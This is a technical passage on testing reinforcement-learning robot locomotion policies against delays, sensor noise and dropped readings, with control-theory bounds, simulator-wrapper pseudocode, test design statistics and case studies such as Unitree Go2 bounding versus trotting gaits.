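People exceed one of these limits when they balance a stick on a fingertip. Milton and colleagues compared this task with a mechanical pendulum and a person standing still. The human reaction delay was longer than the critical delay for simple feedback only in the fingertip task, yet people can keep the stick up for a while. The stick wanders around the upright position without ever settling there. Milton and colleagues suggest that the nervous system lets small tilts drift and reacts only when the angle passes a threshold. Simple feedback can't bring the body to rest upright beyond the critical delay, but a less regular strategy may still keep it from falling. That could be enough for a good return in a task like Walker2D, which allows some tilting.

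### How delay amplifies noise

A predictor has to pay for long delays in another way. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, consider a sensor error that oscillates at some frequency and ask how much real movement it causes. At the worst frequency, the movement is larger than the error by a factor of at least

exp(p · τ)

where p is again the rate at which the body tips over and τ is the total delay from measurement to action. No choice of controller removes this factor. A stick that has begun to fall grows its tilt by exactly exp(p · τ) before the first correction can take effect.

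The proof uses the function T(s), which describes how a sensor error of frequency s turns into movement. Any controller that keeps the stick up must make T equal to 1 at s = p. The delay contributes a factor of exp(−sτ) to T. This factor changes the timing of an oscillation at any real frequency but not its size, so dividing it out leaves the noise amplification unchanged. The remaining function must equal exp(p · τ) at s = p. By the maximum modulus theorem, a stable function of this kind is at least as large at some real frequency as it is at p, so the noise amplification there is at least exp(p · τ).

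For a stick on a moving hand, p = √((M + m)g / (M · l)), where M is the mass of the arm, m is the mass of the stick and l is two thirds of the stick's length. The table uses the masses that Leong and Doyle assume, 3.25 kg for the arm and 0.1 kg for the stick. They consider 0.3 seconds a typical delay for a person who balances by sight.

| Delay | 1.5 m stick (p = 3.18 per second) | 0.3 m stick (p = 7.11 per second) |
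|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| 0.2 s | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 0.3 s | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 s | 4.9 | 35 |

With a 0.3-second delay, a 1 cm error in where the person sees the top of the short stick can become a movement of at least 8.4 cm. For the long stick, the minimum is 2.6 cm. These figures apply to the worst frequency. Ordinary random noise spreads over many frequencies, so its overall effect is usually smaller.

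The same calculation shows that many robot tests are far from impossible. If a humanoid's centre of mass is 0.9 m above the ground, p is about 3.3 per second, and with a 40 ms delay any controller must amplify noise by a factor of at least 1.14. That extra 14% can hardly explain a collapsed return. The limit is stricter for small robots because they tip faster. With a centre of mass only 0.1 m up and the Mini Pupper's 76 ms delay, the minimum factor would be 2.1 for a robot that had to balance like a pendulum, though a robot with four feet on the ground does not have to.

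Sensor placement can limit control even more than delay does. Leong and Doyle show that watching a low point on the stick introduces an additional factor of (q + p)/(q − p), where q = √(g / (l − l₀)) and l₀ < l is the height of the watched point. The stick can rock in a way that leaves a low point almost still, so watching that point reveals little. For a point 0.5 m up the 1.5 m stick, the extra factor is 6.1. With a 0.3 second delay, the total becomes 15.8, nearly twice the figure for the short stick.

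*How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) tests whether learned policies run into this limit. A camera filmed a simulated pole on a cart, and the researchers hid the top of the pole so that the highest visible point was 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7 m up. The bound is a factor of roughly 2 at 0.9 m, 3 at 0.8 m and 4 at 0.7 m. They trained a separate Soft Actor-Critic policy for each combination of height and sensor, and each policy received its last 200 estimates of the point's position. The table gives the average returns, out of a maximum of 500.

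| Highest visible point | Exact position | Depth camera | Colour camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 500 | 500 | 420 |
| 0.9 m | 500 | 500 | 252 |
| 0.8 m | 500 | 471 | 125 |
| 0.7 m | 89 | 93 | 81 |

The colour camera gave the least accurate positions, and its policies' performance fell most as the visible point moved down to 0.8 m, which the bound predicts. But the bound cannot explain the 89 in the bottom row, because an exact position contains no noise to amplify. Xu and colleagues also calculated a linear controller from a model of the cart and pole. Given the same exact position at 0.7 m, it recovered from tilts of up to 6.5°, while the learning trials began with tilts of at most 2.9°. The trials also began with small random speeds and positions, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that the task was possible and the learning failed. Calculating such a controller is a useful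 check when a retrained policy also scores badly.

### Optimal policies with almost no margin

A policy can also be close to the best possible for its training conditions and still fail after a tiny change. The control theorist John Doyle, who later wrote the stick-balancing paper with Leong, proved this in 1978. Engineers already knew that optimal linear control has generous margins, including a phase margin of at least 60°, if the controller reads the whole state exactly. Doyle showed that no such margin is guaranteed when the controller gets only noisy readings of part of the state and has to estimate the rest.

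His counterexample has two variables that both grow without control. The controller measures one of them through noise and estimates the other with a Kalman filter, which combines each measurement with a prediction from a model. Suppose that the motor turns out to be m times as strong as the model assumes. Doyle's equations show that the optimal controller can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(d · f)

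The number d increases with the random disturbances in the system, and f increases with the penalty for errors. Neither can be less than 4, so even in the best case, a motor that is 6.25% too strong makes the loop unstable. As the disturbances and the penalty grow, the permitted error in motor strength shrinks towards zero, so the controller has no guaranteed minimum margin even though it is optimal by its own measure.

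*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) turns this example into a reinforcement learning task with a control step of 0.1 seconds. With the paper's settings, the optimal controller fails if the motor is 0.07% too strong or 2% too weak, and its phase margin is 0.07°. Even at a crossover frequency of 1 rad/s, this phase margin would allow a delay of only 1.2 ms.

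They then used reinforcement learning to search for a policy without Doyle's formulas. The policy had four adjustable numbers and a small memory, and the search improved the numbers step by step from 30,000 random starting points. The best policy's cost was about 8% above the optimum. It had nearly the same weakness as the optimal policy. It failed if the motor was 1.1% too strong or 3.7% too weak, and its phase margin was 0.33°.

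A short delay makes this policy collapse because it depends on the motor responding exactly as it did in training. It doesn't depend on perfect readings, since it learned from one noisy measurement and never had access to the exact state. More random disturbance during training would not have helped, since in Doyle's example this reduces the margins. A stronger motor or a delay changes the feedback loop itself, whereas a disturbance pushes on the system from outside.

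As a remedy, Venkataraman and Seiler tried multiplying the commands in training by a random factor between 1 − b and 1 + b. They used values of b up to 0.4 and repeated the training 20 times at each value. As b increased, the policies tolerated larger errors in the strength and timing of the loop but performed worse under perfect conditions. The same trade-off appeared in a second example, a simplified flexible aircraft.

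The results show that a high return under noise does not guarantee a useful delay margin, but they don't show how often large neural networks have this weakness. Both examples are small linear systems, and Doyle's is deliberately extreme. Venkataraman and Seiler also calculated each policy's exact gradient, which ordinary reinforcement learning would have to estimate from trials.

### What these calculations leave out for legged robots

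The formulas for delay margins assume that a body stays near one posture and always obeys the same equation. They have no direct equivalent for most learned policies, and *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) lists certifying stability among the field's open problems. On a walking robot, the equation changes whenever a foot lands or lifts. A quadruped with four feet on the ground is stable without quick corrections, but in the air it can't push against anything until it lands. Kordos and colleagues note that gaits with flight phases leave little margin for timing errors.

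Springy legs can also react before the computer does. *Hybrid leg compliance enables robots to operate with sensorimotor delays* (2021) describes a robot leg in which a physical spring works alongside the motor. In drops from 1.3 leg lengths, the leg landed successfully with delays of up to 60 ms or with only 20 control steps per second. The spring begins to push as soon as the foot touches the ground, before the first command arrives. A calculation that counted only the motor's feedback would therefore underestimate how much delay such a leg can tolerate.

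Torque limits restrict how large a tilt any controller can correct. Suppose the one-metre pendulum's motor can accelerate it by at most 2 rad/s². Gravity exceeds this at a tilt of 2/9.81 = 0.20 radian, or 11.7°, so no controller can recover from a larger tilt if the pendulum starts at rest. With a delay of 100 ms, the unstable part of the motion grows by a factor of exp(0.313) = 1.37 before the motor can respond, and the largest recoverable tilt drops to 8.5°. The high-gain controller would reach its torque limit at a tilt of only 0.3°, so its calculated margins would apply only to very small movements. *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits* (Mohamed Thangal, More and colleagues, 2026) studies the same combination in animals. Larger animals have longer delays and muscles that are weaker for their size.

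Walking also has a rhythm that can continue without fresh information. Weddington and colleagues recorded the readings that two Mini Pupper policies received in simulation, then played them back to the policies with the joint readings delayed by a further 160 or 320 ms. The policy with memory kept producing its 5.3 Hz stepping pattern, while the commands from the policy without memory shrank and lost their rhythm. The commands did not move a robot in this test, so it does not show whether the robot would have stayed upright.

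*Sensorimotor delays constrain robust locomotion in a 3D kinematic model* describes a simulated fly whose controller predicts future joint angles. Without disturbances, the fly walked realistically with any delay the researchers tried. When they added random disturbances, it could no longer walk realistically with long delays, because it reacted too late to unexpected movements. A delay test on flat ground without pushes can therefore be too easy, since a policy may pass it by repeating a good gait.

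## Adding delays, noise and missing readings to a simulator

The simplest place to add these faults is a wrapper, a layer of code that passes the policy's commands to the simulator and the simulator's readings back to the policy. The wrapper can delay a command by a few steps, or alter or withhold a reading, without changing the simulator's physics.

### A queue for commands and a buffer for readings

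To delay commands by k whole steps, the wrapper keeps them in a queue that starts with k filler commands. At each step it adds the new command at the back and sends the one at the front to the simulator.

```
reset():
    queue = [filler] * k
    return simulator.reset()

step(command):
    queue.add_to_back(command)
    executed = queue.take_from_front()
    return simulator.step(executed)
```

An observation delay works the same way, except that the buffer holds past readings before they reach the policy. The table shows the first six control steps with a two-step action delay, then the same steps with a two-step observation delay.

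| Step | Command issued | Command executed with action delay | Reading received with observation delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a(0) | filler | s(0) |
| 1 | a(1) | filler | s(0) |
| 2 | a(2) | a(0) | s(0) |
| 3 | a(3) | a(1) | s(1) |
| 4 | a(4) | a(2) | s(2) |
| 5 | a(5) | a(3) | s(3) |

The last column repeats s(0) because it follows mjlab, which shortens the delay until the buffer holds enough readings. MuJoCo's built-in delays keep their history in the physics state, but a tester who uses a home-made queue has to save and restore it along with the simulation.

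### The first few steps

The values that initially fill the delay queue control the robot for the first k steps, and zero is often a bad choice. Zero torque commands make the motors go limp, while zero position commands move the legs to the robot's zero angle, wherever that is. The galloping policy of Tan and colleagues could command leg extensions between 1.07 and 2.07 radians, so a queue full of zeros would command a leg position outside that range.

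A longer delay leaves the body uncorrected for longer at the start of a run. An uncorrected one-metre inverted pendulum that starts at rest with a slight tilt leans 2.5 times as far after half a second, the length of 20 steps for the DeepMind walker. A policy that falls after such a start may still have been able to handle delayed feedback well.

The commands that fill the queue before the agent's first action takes effect can also raise the score. In *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, Liotet (2023) gives the example of a task that rewards speed and where the only action is to accelerate. The delayed agent is already moving when it takes control, so it collects more reward than the undelayed one. Liotet's experiments fill the queue with random commands, which is reasonable for many tasks but risky for a body that has to balance.

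A command that holds the starting posture is usually a safer filler. For readings, the first real reading is better than zero, which would give the Gymnasium walker a torso height of 0 m. To check whether the filler commands at the start caused a fall, the tester can execute them for k steps and then let the policy act without delay. If the walker still falls, delayed feedback is not needed to explain the fall.

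### Delays that are not a whole number of steps

The Minitaur's delay of 15 to 19 ms is rarely a whole number of control steps, so Tan and colleagues stored each observation with its measurement time and interpolated between the two nearest to the time they needed.

```
observe(now):
    wanted = now - latency
    find neighbours (t1, s1) and (t2, s2) with t1 <= wanted <= t2
    w = (wanted - t1) / (t2 - t1)
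    return (1 - w) * s1 + w * s2
```

With 6 ms steps and a latency of 17 ms, the simulator interpolates between the readings from 18 ms and 12 ms ago. It gives the policy five sixths of the older reading plus one sixth of the newer one.

Interpolating between two readings works for quantities that change smoothly. But a foot switch outputs only 0 or 1, and interpolation can return 0.5. When an angle wraps from +180° to −180°, the interpolated angle would pass through zero. For such channels, it is better to use the older of the two readings.

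A simulator shouldn't interpolate between commands, because the blend would be a command the policy never issued. In Liotet's description of fractional delays, the previous command continues for part of the control step and then the new one takes over. If the policy runs every 20 ms and the physics every 5 ms, an action delay of 5 ms means one physics step with the old command and three with the new one.

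mjlab rounds delays to whole steps. For a latency between two steps, its manual recommends a random delay with the two nearest whole numbers as limits. This adds jitter, and because mjlab draws both numbers equally often, the average always falls halfway between them. At 50 Hz, a latency of 44 ms would become a mixture of 40 and 60 ms with an average of 50 ms.

### Readings that arrive out of order

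If the wrapper draws a new delay at every step, the delay can jump from zero to two steps, and the policy then receives an older reading than the one it had just before. A real receiver can avoid this by checking timestamps. Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, measured the delays of WiFi messages between a computer and a flying robot, with outliers of up to a second. Their wrapper keeps only the reading with the latest capture time:

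```
send(reading, now):
    in_transit.add(arrival = now + random_delay(),
                   captured = now, value = reading)

receive(now):
    for message in in_transit with arrival <= now:
        if message.captured > latest.captured:
            latest = message
        remove message from in_transit
    return latest.value
```

A command that arrives after a newer one never reaches the motors. With 20 ms steps, newer messages almost always overtook any that took longer than 80 ms to arrive.

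Discarding late readings gives the policy a shorter delay, on average, than the tester specified. Suppose each message takes either one or three steps to arrive, with equal probability. The newest available reading is then one step old half the time, two steps old a quarter of the time and three steps old the remaining quarter. Its average age is 1.75 steps, although the average message takes two. It's therefore worth logging the age of every reading the policy receives.

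Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Signal Delay in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, keep the readings in order in another way. At each step, their wrapper moves forward zero, one or two readings from the last one delivered. Moving zero readings repeats the last one and lengthens the delay by a step, moving one leaves the delay unchanged, and moving two shortens it.

### When observation delay and action delay are equivalent

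Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003) showed in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* that a decision process with constant or random delays can be turned into one without delays that differs only in the size of its state space. In Liotet's restatement, for an observation delay of m steps and an action delay of n steps, the new state consists of the latest available reading and the last m + n commands, so only the sum of the delays matters.

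At step t, the policy's latest reading is s(t − m). The next reading depends on the command that the body executed at step t − m, which the policy issued n steps earlier, at t − m − n. The effect of a command therefore reaches the policy after the same number of steps whether m + n is 2 + 3, 5 + 0 or 0 + 5. Wang and colleagues restate this as a delay-equivalence theorem that includes the policy's computing time and also covers random delays.

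The theorem provides an exact test of the wrapper, using a deterministic policy without memory and a simulator without noise. The policy runs once with an observation delay of k steps and the buffer filled with s(0), then once with an action delay of k steps and the queue filled with the policy's response to s(0). In both runs, the body executes the response to s(0) for the first k + 1 steps and the response to s(t − k) at each later step t. The two trajectories must therefore be identical, and any difference means there is a bug.

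If a single random delay replaces separate observation and action delays, it needs the same distribution as their sum. Two independent delays of 0, 1 or 2 steps, each equally likely, add up to 2 a third of the time, while one delay drawn evenly from 0 to 4 equals 2 only a fifth of the time. If the wrapper discards late messages, losing a reading also affects a policy with memory differently from losing a command. The policy never receives a discarded reading, but a discarded command stays in its action history even though the robot never executed it.

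### When they are not equivalent

Delaying commands can't substitute for delaying readings when sensors have different delays. If joint angles are one step old and body tilt is three steps old, delaying every command by two steps doesn't reproduce the two-step gap between them. A body that pitches at 2 rad/s turns 0.08 radian in two 20 ms steps, so the policy would receive a tilt and joint angles that never occurred together. The wrapper needs a separate delay for each sensor, which mjlab supports. Adlakha, Lall and Goldsmith proved in *Networked Markov Decision Processes With Delays* that a finite history of readings and commands is still enough for optimal control of a network whose parts report with different delays. According to Ramstedt and colleagues, the action history must be long enough to cover the oldest part of the observation.

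Delays can also change the reward an agent receives. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write that in their suite, an agent with an action delay of n steps receives the reward r(s(t), a(t − n)) at step t, while one with an observation delay of n steps receives r(s(t − n), a(t)). This matters for the Minitaur because its reward subtracts the energy it uses, calculated as motor torque times joint velocity, and both values have to come from the same instant. In a test, the safest choice is to compute the return inside the simulator from the true state and the executed command, whatever the policy receives.

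When the reward arrives also matters during training. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht allow it to arrive late if the algorithm discounts it properly. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward that arrives five steps late counts for about 5% less. Liotet notes that if the reward is immediate but the readings are delayed, the reward gives the learner information about a state it hasn't observed yet. When late readings are discarded, Ramstedt and colleagues add up the rewards from the skipped steps so that none are lost.

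The third exception is a fast motor loop inside a slow policy loop. On the Minitaur, the microcontroller moves the motors towards the policy's target positions, using readings only 3 ms old. Suppose such a loop accelerates a joint by 400 times its position error minus 40 times its velocity. By the same calculation as for the pendulum, the loop becomes unstable at a delay of about 32 ms. If a tester means to delay only the policy by 40 ms but delays the motor controller's readings by the same amount, the joint will shake no matter how good the policy is.

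The wrapper should therefore delay the targets and the policy's readings, and the simulator should compute the motor response at a faster rate with its own short delay. Menlo runs its input and output loop at 200 Hz and its policy at 50 Hz because, in early experiments, the simulator's built-in motor model could give the policy cleaner data than the real robot would.

### Four kinds of noise

In the next table, e(t) is the error that the wrapper adds to a reading, and ε(t) is a fresh random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

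| Noise model | Error at step t |
|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian | e(t) = σ · ε(t) |
| Fixed bias | e(t) = b, with b drawn once per episode |
| Slow drift | e(t) = e(t − 1) + δ · ε(t) |
| Time-correlated | e(t) = ρ · e(t − 1) + σ · √(1 − ρ²) · ε(t) |

The square root in the last row keeps the error's standard deviation at σ, if the first error is also drawn with that standard deviation. The correlation ρ depends on the step length, so 0.9 at 50 Hz corresponds to √0.9, or about 0.95, at 100 Hz.

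Drift grows over an episode. After n steps its standard deviation is δ · √n, so a drift that typically reaches 0.05 radian after a minute at 50 Hz needs δ = 0.0009 radian. In a long episode the drift may need a cap.

Averaging n readings divides the standard deviation of independent noise by √n. If each error has variance σ², the variances add, so the sum of n errors has variance nσ², and dividing the sum by n leaves a variance of σ²/n. Averaging does not reduce a constant bias b, because the n biases sum to nb and dividing by n gives b again.

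The next table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error after averaging. The noise's standard deviation and the bias are both 0.05 radian, the upper limits that Tan and colleagues used for the Minitaur's IMU in training. The true reading is assumed to stay constant.

| Readings averaged | Independent noise | Correlated noise (ρ = 0.9) | Independent noise plus bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.071 |
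| 4 | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.056 |
| 25 | 0.010 | 0.035 | 0.051 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.021 | 0.050 |

Averaging 25 readings removes 80% of the independent noise but only 30% of the correlated noise. At 50 Hz, the average also lags the body's current state by 240 ms.

If a test combines noise with random delays, the wrapper should add the noise before a reading enters the buffer. A reading that the policy receives twice then has the same error both times, as it would on a robot, where the error is set at the moment of measurement. If the wrapper adds noise after the buffer, each repeat has a new error, and the policy can reduce the noise by averaging the repeats, which it couldn't do on a robot.

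Interpolation is the exception because mixing two noisy readings reduces the noise. If their noise is independent and equally large, an even mixture has a standard deviation 29% lower than either reading. When the delay is constant but not a whole number of time steps, no reading repeats, so the wrapper can interpolate the exact states first and add noise afterwards.

A policy acting on a delayed, noise-free reading needs only that reading and the commands issued since it was taken. If the reading is noisy, the policy instead needs the probability of each possible state at the time of the reading, along with those commands, according to *Markov decision processes with noise-corrupted and delayed state observations* (1999). Estimating these probabilities generally requires earlier readings too.

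### Dropped and stuck readings

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues specify these faults in their realworldrl-suite with two numbers, the probability that a channel fails and the number of steps the failure lasts. Each channel fails independently, and the default value for a dropped one is zero. In pseudocode, with a separate counter for each channel i:

```
if remaining[i] == 0 and random() < probability:
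    remaining[i] = duration
    held[i] = 0 if dropped else last_output[i]
if remaining[i] > 0:
    reading[i] = held[i]
    remaining[i] = remaining[i] - 1
last_output[i] = reading[i]
```

The suite's `observations_prob` and `observations_steps` settings hold the two numbers, and matching settings apply the faults to commands. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also defined three levels of difficulty that combine many faults. The table lists the faults that matter here, and its last row is calculated from the code above.

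| Setting | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action delay (steps) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Observation delay (steps) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Gaussian noise on readings and on commands (standard deviation) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Probability of a dropped reading | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Duration of a dropped reading (steps) | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Share of time a channel is missing | 1% | 21% | 53% |

Stuck readings have the same probabilities and durations. With a probability of 0.05 and outages of five steps, each channel is missing about a fifth of the time. The walker in the suite has 18 channels, and all of them work at once in only 1.5% of steps. The four-legged body has 78, so even at the easy level it gets a complete reading less than half the time. The same setting is therefore a harder test for a robot with more sensors.

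Replacing a dropped reading with zero causes only a small error for a joint that swings around zero, but a torso height of zero means that the robot is lying on the floor. If the policy rescales its inputs and the height averages 1.2 m with a standard deviation of 0.05 m, the network receives that zero as −24. A height stuck at its last reading would usually be close to the true value. This may partly explain why stuck readings did less harm than dropped ones in the mildest tests by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues.

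Some wrappers mark missing values. netrl's *Single-Observer Environments* fills the gaps with zeros too, but adds a list that shows which readings are real. The list is useful for training a new policy, but a policy already trained without it as input can't use it.

The suite's noise settings have no option for sensor bias or drift. Its random walks and gradual drifts apply to physical properties such as friction and leg length, and change them between episodes. To simulate a drifting sensor, the tester has to write a few lines of code.

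### Checking the wrapper

With all faults set to zero and the same random seed, the wrapper must reproduce the unwrapped simulator's return exactly. The noise needs its own random number generator, because otherwise switching the noise on also changes the starting positions. Other errors need more specific checks.

| Error | Check |
|---|---|
| Noise leaks into the reward | Replay a recorded list of commands with and without noise. Rewards and episode length must be identical. |
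| Exact velocity remains beside noisy position | Freeze the body, take 1,000 readings and compute the standard deviation of each channel. An exact channel gives zero. |
| Noise is added after normalization | Convert the network's inputs back to physical units and compare their errors with the intended ones. |
| The action history doesn't match the delay | Issue numbered commands and print the history, the queue and the executed command at one step. |
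| The delay is one step too long or too short | Send a single pulse and count the steps until a reading changes. |
| Old commands survive a reset | Run the same episode twice in a row with the same seed. The trajectories must be identical. |

The first error is easy to make when the simulator computes the reward from the same list of numbers that the wrapper has changed. A noisy height reading can then even end the episode while the robot is still upright. Replaying recorded commands exposes the mistake because the commands don't depend on the readings, so the robot's body moves identically in both runs. Robust Gymnasium, a collection of tasks with built-in disturbances, avoids the confusion by making disturbed observations and disturbed rewards separate options, as its page *Observation Disruptor* explains.

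Adding noise to position but leaving velocity exact can make the test much easier, since a policy with memory could add up the velocities to track changes in position. If the robot calculates velocity from successive positions, as the Mini Pupper does, the wrapper should calculate it from successive noisy positions.

Noise of 0.05 added after normalization equals 0.015 radian for a joint angle with a standard deviation of 0.3 radian, but 0.2 rad/s for a joint velocity with a standard deviation of 4 rad/s. The averages and standard deviations used for normalization must stay frozen during a fixed-policy test. If they keep updating, the normalization gradually adjusts to the fault, and the test no longer measures the policy as it was when training ended.

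The action history should contain the commands as the policy issued them, up to the most recent one. With a delay of two steps, the last two entries before the policy chooses a(5) should be a(3) and a(4), because the latest reading doesn't yet reflect their effects. If they are a(1) and a(2), the wrapper has recorded the executed commands or delayed the history along with the sensor readings. The history must also cover the whole delay. When testing a fixed policy, the tester can't lengthen the history because the network accepts a fixed number of inputs, so if the delay is longer than the history, some pending commands will be missing from the policy's input.

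In the pulse test, a command issued at step t first affects the reading at step t + 1, even without any added delay, because the physics has to advance before anything moves. An added delay of two steps should therefore produce a response after three.

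## Testing a finished policy without retraining it

Once the wrapper passes its checks, the tester can run a fixed-policy test, which takes only simulated episodes.

### Freezing the policy and pairing the runs

The tester freezes the network's weights and input normalization in both the clean and the faulty runs. If the policy has memory, the memory works normally during an episode but starts each one empty. Many algorithms train a policy to draw its commands at random around a preferred value. The tester can keep that randomness or always use the preferred value, but has to do the same in both runs, because random commands are already a form of action noise.

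Each episode with faults should have a matching fault-free episode with the same starting state, terrain and target speed. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 600 in both conditions and a correlation of 0.8 within pairs. The difference within a pair then has a standard deviation of 600 · √(2 · (1 − 0.8)) = 379, compared with 849 for two unrelated episodes. With 50 pairs, the standard error of the average loss is about 54 points instead of 120. Without pairing, the tester would need five times as many episodes for the same precision. Pairing helps less when the fault makes most runs end in falls at unpredictable times, because the paired returns are then only weakly correlated.

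The tester increases one fault at a time, starting at zero and continuing past the value measured on the robot, until the policy fails. *MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated human body with 416 muscles. It tests five levels of noise on the muscle commands, from 0 to 0.20, and five on the sensor readings, from 0 to 0.10. A third sweep varies muscle strength.

Faults are tested together after each has been tested alone. Because delay amplifies noise, a policy that tolerates either one may fail with both. Suppose a policy always stays up in clean runs, and in 90% of runs with either noise or delay. If the two faults caused falls independently, it would stay up in 81% of runs with both, so a result of 30% would mean that they aggravate each other. Testing noise, delay and dropped readings at five levels each, including zero, takes 13 settings one at a time but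 125 in every combination. Combining the faults only at the values measured on the robot takes fewer runs. The difficulty levels of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues apply many faults at once, so a failure there doesn't show which fault caused it.

### Curves, falls and training seeds

Ou and colleagues summarize each sweep by the area under the curve of success against perturbation size. This makes policies easy to rank, but very different curves can have the same area. The next table shows two invented policies, with the area divided by the width of the range of perturbation sizes so that a perfect policy scores 1.

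| Noise scale | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A succeeds in | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.625 |
| Policy B succeeds in | 100% | 80% | 60% | 45% | 30% | 0.625 |

Policy A is the better choice for a robot with noise of 0.10 but is useless for one with 0.15. The area under the curve also depends on how well the policy performs in the simulator without noise. A policy that succeeds in 40% of runs at every noise level gets an area of 0.4, even though noise doesn't lower its success rate. A report should therefore include the whole curve, with extra noise levels tested near any sudden drop.

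The return alone doesn't show how a policy failed. In Walker2D, a policy that walks at 4 m/s for all 1,000 steps earns about 5,000 points, ignoring the small torque penalty. With a fault, it might slow to 1.5 m/s and stay up, or keep its speed and fall at step 500. Both episodes earn about 2,500 points, but only the fall would break a robot. The share of episodes that end in a fall and the time until the fall are therefore worth reporting alongside the return. Estimating the fall rate takes many episodes, because with 100 episodes and a true rate near 50%, the measured rate can easily be 10 percentage points off.

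More episodes do not help with the differences between training runs. The same algorithm produces a different policy from each random seed, and two policies with equal clean scores can react very differently to a fault. If S is the standard deviation between seeds, E the standard deviation between episodes of one policy, n the number of seeds and m the number of episodes per seed, the average return is uncertain by

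√(S²/n + E²/(n · m))

Suppose the standard deviation of scores is S = 800 points between training seeds and E = 600 points between episodes of one policy. Running a thousand episodes of a single policy then estimates the algorithm's average score with a standard error of about 800 points. Spreading the same thousand episodes over ten seeds reduces the error to 254. Testers need multiple seeds to support a claim about a training method, but not to judge whether one particular policy is fit for a robot.

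### Two gaits and a 20 ms delay

Kordos and colleagues tried two policies for the Unitree Go2 in a fixed-policy test and on the robot itself. Each policy set target joint positions 50 times a second, using joint readings, body tilt and rotation, its previous command and a map of the ground's height around the robot. Both were trained with limits on torque, joint speed and other quantities that could damage the hardware. The difference was that training also penalized one of them for mechanical power, which is each joint's torque multiplied by its speed.

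The policy trained without the penalty learned to bound, with all four feet off the ground at times, while the one trained with it learned to trot on diagonal pairs of legs. The bounding policy looked stronger in simulation, reaching an average terrain level of 3.72 over 12 seeds, compared with 3.11 for the trotting policy, but it used about four times as much energy per metre on flat ground.

Kordos and colleagues then ran fixed versions of both policies over identical terrain, with and without an action delay of 20 ms (one control step). Neither policy had been trained with this delay. The table shows the results, where velocity error is the root-mean-square difference from the commanded velocity.

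| | Bounding policy | Trotting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Time with no foot on the ground | 22–26% | 0% |
| Velocity error without delay | 0.17 m/s | 0.19 m/s |
| Velocity error with 20 ms delay | 0.47 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| Robot: flat ground | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Robot: 10 cm and 20 cm obstacles, then a 25% down ramp | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Robot: 12% up ramp, then a 10 cm platform | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

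A single step of delay multiplied the bounding policy's tracking error by 2.8 and the trotting policy's by 1.4, so the bounding policy went from having the lower error to having the higher one. A tester who chose between them by clean tracking error or terrain level would have picked the bounding policy.

An average velocity error combines the effects of poor tracking and falls. A robot told to move at 1 m/s could reach an error of 0.47 by lying still for a fifth of the time and tracking as well as before for the rest, or by tracking badly throughout without falling. Kordos and colleagues illustrate one run on rough ground in which the bounding robot tipped over after about five seconds while the trotting one carried on, so falls may explain part of the increase.

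They attribute the difference to the flight phases, which leave little room for late commands. This is plausible, but the gaits differed in other ways too. The bounding policy's vertical body acceleration was 250% higher, its joint acceleration 65% higher and its 95th-percentile ground force 35% higher. The test also included only one delay, so it doesn't show at what delay the trotting policy would fail.

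### What five trials on a robot can support

On the robot, both policies had a target walking speed of 1 m/s, and any manual intervention counted as a failure. The policies performed the same on flat ground and differed only on the obstacle courses. Five trials per policy are few, but we can calculate how unlikely the results would be if the two policies were equally good.

On the course with the down ramp, four of the ten trials succeeded. There are 210 ways to choose four trials out of ten, and all four belong to the trotting policy in only five of them. Chance alone would therefore produce a result this one-sided 2.4% of the time, or 4.8% counting equally one-sided results in favour of bounding. On the other course, two of the ten trials failed. Both belong to the bounding policy in 10 of the 45 possible arrangements, or 22%, so this result is weak evidence by itself. The probability that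 chance alone would produce both results in the trotting policy's favour is about 1 in 190.

The trotting policy was therefore probably better on these courses, but the trials don't show by how much. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 0 to 52% for 0 successes in 5 trials, 28% to 99% for 4, and 48% to 100% for 5. On the second course, 15 trials per policy with the same success rates (9 of 15 and 15 of 15) would have reduced the probability of a difference this large arising by chance from 22% to 0.8%. More trials with the same two networks would not show how policies trained from other seeds behave.

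The hardware results are consistent with the delay test, but they do not prove that delay caused the falls. On the two obstacle courses, the bounding policy broke its most frequently violated operating limit in 14 to 16% of control steps, compared with about 1% for the trotting policy. Some of the failures might have happened because the motors could not deliver what the policy commanded. Separating the causes would require changing only the delay on the robot.

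### Policies that run at 5 to 200 Hz

Control frequency also affects how much delay a policy can tolerate. Gangapurwala, Campanaro and Havoutis (2022), in *Learning Low-Frequency Motion Control for Robust and Dynamic Robot Locomotion*, trained policies for the ANYmal C quadruped at frequencies from 5 to 200 Hz. They did not randomize the physics during training, but they used a neural network that imitates the real motors' response, so training already included some motor lag.

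To test robustness, they ran each policy 100 times on simulated ground with bumps of up to 15 cm, using the same random headings for every policy. A run failed if the body tilted by more than 72°, the robot collided with itself or its body hit the ground. They also measured, to the nearest 5 ms, the longest actuation delay each policy could handle without failing. The last column of the table gives these delays in control steps.

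| Policy frequency | Control step | Longest tolerated delay | In control steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Hz | 200 ms | 90 ms | 0.45 |
| 10 Hz | 100 ms | 90 ms | 0.9 |
| 25 Hz | 40 ms | 65 ms | 1.6 |
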